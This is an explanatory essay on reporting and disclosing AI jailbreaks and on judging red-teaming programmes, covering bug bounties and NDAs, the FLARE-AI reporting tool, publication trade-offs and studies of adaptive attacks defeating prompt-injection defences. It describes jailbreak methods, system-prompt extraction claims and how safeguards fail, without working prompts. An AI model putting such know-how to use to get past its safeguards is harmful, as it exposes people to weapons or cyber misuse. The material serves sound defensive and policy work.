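Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers and extract detailed information about biological threats. Participants receive a set of test questions and free access to a copy of the latest protected model. They may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, but Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists the top reward as $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. Those earlier rounds also covered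 chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel's terms, which let researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies. They suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because the US government had just forced the model offline, not because cyberattacks are more dangerous.

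Finders who want neither an NDA nor a reward have other options at Anthropic, including a form for universal biological jailbreaks on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page (January 2026 version). This form qualifies the essay's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such a finding. However, the page does not commit Anthropic to replying or give a date after which the finder may publish.

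The company's ordinary security bounty offers better protection, but it is unclear whether this extends to jailbreaks. In its policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three working days, to take no legal action against good-faith researchers, and never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But it puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to email them instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) makes a similar exclusion and gives a different email address. Someone who emails a jailbreak therefore can't be sure the legal promise covers them. In both policies, Anthropic supports publication in principle, but asks finders to wait for its written agreement and sets no limit on how long that may take.

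OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of its biosafety questions, from a new chat, without triggering moderation. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this temporary contest into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. OpenAI also runs bounties for other safety and security problems. According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, one of them, for prompts that extract users' private data, is open to the public.

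The other large American developers accept fewer kinds of findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) noted that Google's reward programme accepted several kinds of attack on models, including model theft and the extraction of training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same exclusion a year later and say that Meta and SpaceXAI also leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes, which concentrate on conventional flaws such as access to other users' accounts.

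### Unanswered reports and the case for secrecy

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience with one company, but a person ought to answer a report of that kind.

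Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company records a danger but fails to deal with it, an injured person could use the record to argue that the company was negligent. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. None of this shows why xAI failed to answer, since an overworked or badly organised safety team would have produced the same result.

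The essay criticises NDAs mainly for having no end date. In computer security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could meanwhile warn others who were affected. The AI bounties require permanent silence, and it isn't clear whether participants may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them.

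Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's terms protect its test questions and the details of its classifiers, both of which would help an attacker. Attackers can also adapt even a repaired jailbreak into variants that the repair doesn't block. These are reasons to withhold working prompts and test questions, but they hardly justify forbidding a researcher to say, a year after the repair, that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

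Google has made a more fundamental objection, that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or complain that it breaks the law in their country. Neither tool lets the user describe the method behind the answer or guarantees a response.

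Developers can often block a particular jailbreak technique quickly, as Anthropic did with the one that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, although Google is right that no one knows a complete fix for jailbreaks in general. The fact that jailbreaks are a long-term problem is also a poor reason to turn away information about them. The work of sorting thousands of trivial reports would be a stronger objection, but Anthropic and OpenAI limit that work by asking only for universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects.

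In their essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for NDAs that let testers describe a finding in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also ask companies to publish their rules for grading reports, let an independent expert hear appeals, and keep their programmes open all year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties are now open all year. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive and grade reports, tell every affected developer at once, and set the publication date. Participating companies would pay for the rewards.

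### FLARE-AI and the proposal behind it

Researchers had been working towards a clearing house since 2024. That year, a workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard reports, and hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON tested a reporting process with an independent panel to settle disputes. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel announced a proposal by 34 authors for handling flaws that outsiders find. It called for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center.

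The centre would send each report to everyone who might help fix the problem, from data suppliers to app makers. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and deal with companies that wanted more time. One reason for having a centre is that outsiders often can't tell which products contain a particular model.

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) implements the form and some of the routing. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues audited 12 existing reporting systems (*FLARE-AI*, 2026), run by AI developers, computer-security bodies, a bounty platform, and organisations that record AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine let the finder publish, and eight had some arrangement for sharing reports or coordinating repairs.

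These figures describe stated policies, and the audit found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. A company's policy can also differ between forms. The audit counts Anthropic among the companies that allow publication, but it covered Anthropic's security form, not its biological bounty.

The researchers identified five design problems and built FLARE-AI around them.

| Design problem | Example from the audit | What FLARE-AI does |
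|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes | Lists 15 systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories don't match | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty covers only three | Accepts every kind of flaw and sorts it afterwards |
| Forms ask for too much or miss what matters | Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had no standard place for the model's version | Requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only the relevant ones |
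| Recipients rarely coordinate | Finders filled in several forms with much the same information | Produces one report for several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to hold | Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | Asks about such material first and directs the finder to the proper authorities |

The tester starts the form by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the email assistant discussed earlier, a tester who found the leak before any attacker did would answer no, yes and no, and would then see questions about a possible attacker but not about actual victims. The software uses the systems the tester names to suggest which company policies the flaw may violate and who should receive the report.

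FLARE-AI writes the report in a structured, machine-readable format, so a recipient can load it into an existing database without retyping it. The tester can choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The tester can also download the finished report without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

One of these recipients is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for this work. Specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers and other companies affected. They can also give the flaw a number in the standard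 public list of vulnerabilities and publish a notice about it. This is the part of the system that most resembles the centre proposed in 2025, because it provides people who can negotiate with companies rather than just a form.

FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call it a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations, which have agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gives the finder a report and a list of places to send it. This still saves time, because filing separate forms with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

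Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. These trials improved the wording and layout, but they can't show whether FLARE-AI will lead to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work. Developers can still ignore reports sent through FLARE-AI, so it would not have obliged xAI to answer Barton-Cooper.

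Sending one report to many recipients also risks making an unrepaired flaw public, because some incident databases publish what they receive. FLARE-AI preselects suitable databases along with developers, so a finder with a working jailbreak should check the list and send the prompt only to organisations that can repair the flaw or keep it confidential. The researchers warn that attackers might target any collection of unrepaired flaws, which is one reason not to store reports centrally.

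### Exchange between developers and a government process

Developers can also warn one another directly, as Anthropic did before it published its research on many-shot jailbreaking. The Frontier Model Forum has since brokered an agreement under which member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information. Companies can use this kind of agreement to share details that are too dangerous to publish, and to share fixes as well as warnings. For example, one company could give the others the examples it used to train a new classifier.

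Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish figures on how much they share. The agreement also doesn't cover non-members, including most companies that build products on other people's models. A finder who wants a small developer to know about a flaw still has to contact the developer directly or go through a body such as CERT/CC.

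Governments already have some reporting channels. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, offers a form for security incidents, but Longpre and colleagues found that it has 28 to 45 fields and no provision for publication. The form is meant for organisations reporting an attack on their systems, so it is poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks.

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, CNAS proposed a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce and rate reported jailbreaks, and meet model developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also share their results within government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limited the danger.

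Officials could tell rival companies about a shared weakness without their permission, and might know whether criminals or foreign governments were already using it. But CNAS does not explain what happens if the agencies refuse to authorise publication, or whether the decision would bind a researcher who had signed nothing. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so some researchers would doubt that it wanted every weakness fixed. A deadline after which the finder could publish a general account would partly address this concern.

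### The argument over publication

Publishing a technique lets other red teams try it on their own products. Crescendo became a standard test largely because Microsoft released a program for running it. Publication also presses slow companies to fix flaws. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release fixes much sooner.

The same write-up can help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks. Such attackers probably gain much more from a prompt they can copy than from an explanation of why it works.

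Experience with software supports openness, but it applies only partly to jailbreaks. Anthropic notes that the security community has long considered responsible disclosure of software flaws beneficial, since defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Thousands of organisations have to install the repair for a flaw in a common program, so they all need to hear about it. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can protect every user against a jailbreak at once, so a private report achieves most of what publication would, provided the developer acts on it.

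That condition is often not met, and a private report to one developer does not help the others. Companies that build products on the model may also be able to add their own filter if they know about the technique. Publication is therefore easiest to justify when many companies share the weakness or the developer has ignored it, and hardest to justify for a working prompt that gets weapon instructions from a single model whose developer is already repairing it.

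Strict secrecy can also lead to public disclosure, because a skilled person who refuses the terms may post the jailbreak on social media, where the developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else. Users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one with relevant skills wrote that an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of what most researchers will do.

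Claims on social media are hard to check. Soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had got past its safeguards by using several AI agents together, and he posted what he described as the model's system prompt. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, and it did not confirm that the system prompt was genuine. Even a genuine system prompt would have proved little, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't regard their exposure as a security risk.

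In July Pliny said that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Withholding the method keeps it from attackers, but readers can't tell whether the jailbreak works on many subjects, whether its answers are accurate, or whether it exists, and developers can't fix the weakness unless he gives them the details privately. He could have an independent tester, such as AISI or FAR.AI, run the jailbreak on a fixed set of requests and publish only the success rate. That would give readers evidence while telling attackers little more than that a weakness exists.

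### Choices in writing up a finding

Before sharing an attack outside the company, a red team has to decide how much of the method to describe. If it explains the mechanism, other red teams learn which weakness to test and developers learn what to repair. It can demonstrate the mechanism on a harmless goal, such as making a model break a rule about pineapples, and give the working prompts only to affected developers and trusted testers.

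Withholding an attack's prompts and code makes it harder for defenders to test their products, because a team that has to rebuild the attack from the paper may do it badly and wrongly conclude that its product is safe. Withholding them also probably delays attackers less than it used to, now that AI agents can rebuild published attacks quickly. If a technique is dangerous enough, the paper may have to leave out part of the mechanism too.

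The finder also has to choose when to publish. It helps to set a publication date in the first report, counted from the day it is sent, so that a company can't delay publication by not replying. Russinovich and colleagues gave companies three months to respond to Crescendo. A finder who hears nothing can use the remaining time to contact CERT/CC or a government institute. If the developer announces a fix before the publication date, the finder should test it with a few variants of the attack before treating the matter as closed.

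Waiting to publish achieves less in two situations. If the technique is already circulating, attackers have it and other defenders need to know. If the affected model has downloadable weights, a fix won't change the copies people already have. In the second case, the author should give companies that host the model time to add filters, and should be more cautious about ever releasing the prompts.

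The author must decide which models to name. Naming them helps customers choose a safer product and encourages companies to fix weaknesses, because companies dislike appearing on such a list. But attackers can also use a table of success rates to choose which model to try first. Once a company has fixed the weakness, naming its model adds little danger, and the author can give the version and test date so that readers don't apply an old result to a new model. If one company out of five has left the weakness open, the author could publish the results for the four repaired models and say that a fifth remains vulnerable. Withholding the name protects that model's users for a while, but it also protects the company from criticism. To limit how long this lasts, the author can set a date for adding the name and tell the company in advance.

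## Judging whether a red-teaming programme is adequate

People outside a company usually learn about its red-teaming from a few sentences in a launch document. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, mentions "targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities" and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

AISI, the British government's testing institute, also attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.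 Details about time, coverage and retesting help a reader judge the programme far more than the word "targeted".

### Seven questions to ask

Feffer and colleagues wrote questions for red-teaming organisers about the stages before, during and after an exercise. An outside reader can learn a lot from a shorter list.

| Question | A weak answer | What to look for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target the product as released? | "We tested the model" | The version, the date, the active safeguards, and a retest of whatever changed before launch |
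| Did the attackers know the defences? | Testers had no description of the filters, and the company treats their failure as proof of strength | At least some testers with a full description |
| How much time and money did they have? | A count of testers or prompts | Hours per tester, total cost and computing |
| Could they adapt? | Software sent a fixed list of prompts and counted the refusals | Testers who changed their attacks after seeing the results, over a stated number of rounds |
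| Who chose the harms? | The developer alone | Outsiders who could add harms, and a list of those that nobody tested |
| What changed afterwards? | "The findings helped us improve safety" | Each serious finding, its repair and the result of the retest |
| Could the result have delayed release? | Testing ended the day before launch | A limit set in advance, and a named person who could enforce it |

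It matters whether the attackers knew the defences because a company can't count on keeping them secret. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attack on one defence against prompt injection succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence's design and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The researchers therefore advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system. OpenAI partly did this in 2025, when it gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. A test without such help can still show what a casual attacker could do.

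Figures for time and money need interpretation. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined lasted six or seven months before release, while crowds of testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. None of the six had a complete account of its cost. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is a lot of computing, but a reader also needs to know what the search found and how varied its attacks were.

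The choice of harms can leave a whole area untested even when the rest of the work is excellent. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms on which nearly everyone agrees, such as leaks of private data. Company programmes have different gaps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a few severe risks and give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. The millions of sexualised pictures that Grok produced around the start of 2026 are among the harms that get less attention.

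### Does the label still guarantee little?

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 study examined six red-teaming exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON event. Some exercises looked for specific dangers to national security and others for anything "harmful". The organisers published examples of the bad behaviour they had found for only three of the exercises. They also often left out details of their fixes, so readers couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the risks.

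All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They didn't dismiss the method, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

The lack of blocked releases is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers found their cases through news stories and public reports, so they may have missed models that companies quietly abandoned after testing. Developers can also repair a model instead of withholding it. But Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own team has a conflict of interest, and that outsiders who might recommend stopping a launch usually have no power to stop it. These are good reasons to expect few blocked releases.

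Some of this has improved. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that the European Union, South Korea and California have introduced legal transparency requirements. Outside testing has also become more continuous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both government bodies tested successive versions of the company's safeguards. AISI says its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that its work with developers has led to fixes. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and retests.

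However, in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks. Developers also varied widely in how much they disclosed about their safeguards. The government tests are voluntary, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, so a company that expects bad results can decline to take part.

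Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a jailbreak, but this doesn't show that a company's red team can delay a release. The US government acted after launch, and the developer disagreed with its assessment of the danger.

Feffer and colleagues' criticism still applies to the term "red-teaming", because a company can use it for an afternoon of prompting as well as for a six-month campaign. It applies much less to a programme that names its outside testers, gives them several versions to attack and publishes the retests.

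### Testing too late or too narrowly

Majumdar and colleagues object that even a thorough test of a finished model comes too late. They want AI developers to red-team at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the team would ask who might suffer if the product succeeded and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and to other systems that still depend on the retired one.

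The email assistant from the discussion of scoping shows the value of asking questions early. Testing the finished product would reveal that a hidden instruction can make it send private messages to a stranger. At the design stage, someone could have asked whether it needed to write to strangers. Removing that ability takes almost no work while the product is still a plan, but doing so later may upset customers who already use it. The testers in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described the same difficulty with findings that arrived just before launch.

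Majumdar and colleagues support their proposal with history and reasoning, but they don't compare projects that did and didn't use it. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. Early questioning can't replace later tests, because nobody can tell from a plan which jailbreaks will work on the finished model. If "red-teaming" covers everything from a planning meeting to the deletion of old data, the term becomes even vaguer than Feffer and colleagues found it. A company can avoid this by recording the early review separately from the later tests, with its own questions and decisions, so that readers can check whether both took place.

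Their point about follow-up is easier to apply. They consider red-teaming performative unless someone tracks the findings, ranks them, makes repairs and checks that they cause no new problems. They don't expect an organisation to fix everything, so a good report can include risks that it knowingly accepted.

Sinha and colleagues instead criticise AI red teams for neglecting methods long established in computer security. Besides the missing pre-engagement stage, they note that none of the 99 AI papers in a review they cite reported scanning a system for weak points, analysing the vulnerabilities found, or exploiting ordinary software. They also describe most open-source tools for AI red-teaming as poorly maintained research code that tests the model but not the software around it.

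This criticism applies more to the research literature than to the largest companies. Microsoft's team found a conventional flaw in a video-processing service, and Google's conventional hackers sometimes break into the network before the AI specialists begin. The complaint about tools is also less valid now, since PyRIT and garak receive regular releases and PyRIT can attack a whole application. But a small company that copies its methods from academic papers could easily test the chatbot without testing the server.

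Sinha and colleagues also respond to the opposing view that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own methods and institutions, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it counts as an AI problem. As an example of the harm caused by poor coordination, they cite a method for extracting a model's training data. Its discoverers told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

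The reply is convincing for an agent with access to company files, because an intruder may combine a prompt injection with a stolen password. It is less convincing for a companion app that encourages a lonely user's delusions, because there is no intruder and a network scan would not detect the harm. Sinha and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend consulting psychologists about such harms. A reader can therefore expect any programme to have rules of engagement and a written threat model, but to include scans and break-ins only where the product has something an attacker could break into.

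### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study of twelve defences, provides the strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests. The defences included protective instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. All four approaches failed against attackers who kept adapting their methods. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed public test, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

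The researchers held an online competition with over 500 participants, who did even better than the software. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. That took the combined attempts of the whole group, so a company with a red team of five shouldn't expect the same coverage.

The study is a limited guide to commercial products. The researchers mostly attacked each defence separately, while a real product may combine several with account bans and monitoring. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. They still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

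Attack catalogues are still useful despite these results, because the researchers took known ideas and tuned them patiently to each defence rather than inventing a fundamentally new kind of attack. A catalogue of techniques is therefore a good starting point for an adaptive attacker, but rerunning a list of old prompts is not enough. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion when they built their leaderboard. They expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to work badly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts using the same underlying mechanisms.

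Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard under which known or easily discovered combinations of common jailbreaks should not reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protections that other developers already use, but one that passes may still be easy to break by another method, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

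As with GPT-5.6 Sol, it is unclear whether GPT-5.5's safeguards were repaired or the tests were too weak. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak after OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but they used fixed attacks, which may have missed remaining weaknesses. Only another attempt by skilled people who could adapt their attacks would settle the question.

A fixed test can help a team decide which subjects its expert red-teamers should test. Using models from the two most vulnerable developers, Timm and colleagues compared random combinations of known techniques with combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The red-teamer's attacks succeeded more often, but mostly in the same subjects where the random ones did best. Across ten pairs of model and subject, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.93. A team could therefore run its catalogue first and then give its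 experts the subjects where the most attacks succeeded. If the first run finds nothing, as happened with the best-protected models, the experts have to choose subjects by the severity of the possible harm.

An outside reader should ask what share of the effort went into adaptive attacks, and whether those attacks exposed any weaknesses the catalogue missed. If a company reports only that its model passed thousands of known attacks, it has shown that old problems haven't returned. This is worth knowing after every update, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who reads its refusals and tries something else.

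### Raising the cost of attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the work of securing AI will never be complete. They see the practical aim of red-teaming as making an attack cost more than it is worth, even if determined attackers nearly always succeed. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will produce it. Training can make that prompt harder to find, but can't remove it. They want repeated rounds of attack and repair, and laws that punish attackers and require companies to meet strict security standards.

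They hope that better design will largely contain prompt injection, as it has the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited heavily in the early 2000s. That is possible, though David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests that prompt injection may be harder to contain.

The argument that repairs should increase the effort an attack takes is sensible, but a company can use it to excuse almost any result if nobody measures that effort. When a red team still breaks a product after a year of repairs, the company can say that the work is never finished. Readers can distinguish slow progress from none only if the company reports how much effort attacks took before and after the repairs, with the same goals and equally skilled attackers.

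Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that most models were cheap to jailbreak. Some now take much more time or money to jailbreak, as AISI's expert times and FAR.AI's cost estimates showed. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that, in developers' own figures for prompt injection, the success rate within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained fairly high.

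The gains are uneven. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 closed the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects. More capable models aren't automatically safer either. In data from a public competition, AISI found that a model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most, which suggests that paying for red-teaming and repair can help.

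The expert time needed to find a jailbreak can also fall suddenly. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026, produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours measured before then may overstate the protection that remains. A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once. If finding it costs $14,000 and a thousand people use it, the cost is $14 per person. Monitoring and quick repairs therefore affect the cost per person, because they limit how long the jailbreak stays useful.

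How much time and money an attack should require depends on the attacker. A few hours of skilled work may discourage someone who wants to write spam, but $14,000 would hardly deter a government or a well-funded terrorist group. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, as Timm and colleagues warn, so one company's improvement may simply send them elsewhere. This matters less when the protected model can do something its rivals can't. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can then delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. On that argument, a company should report how long its safeguards are likely to hold as well as the time and money needed to break them, and should test them again whenever a new method of attack appears.
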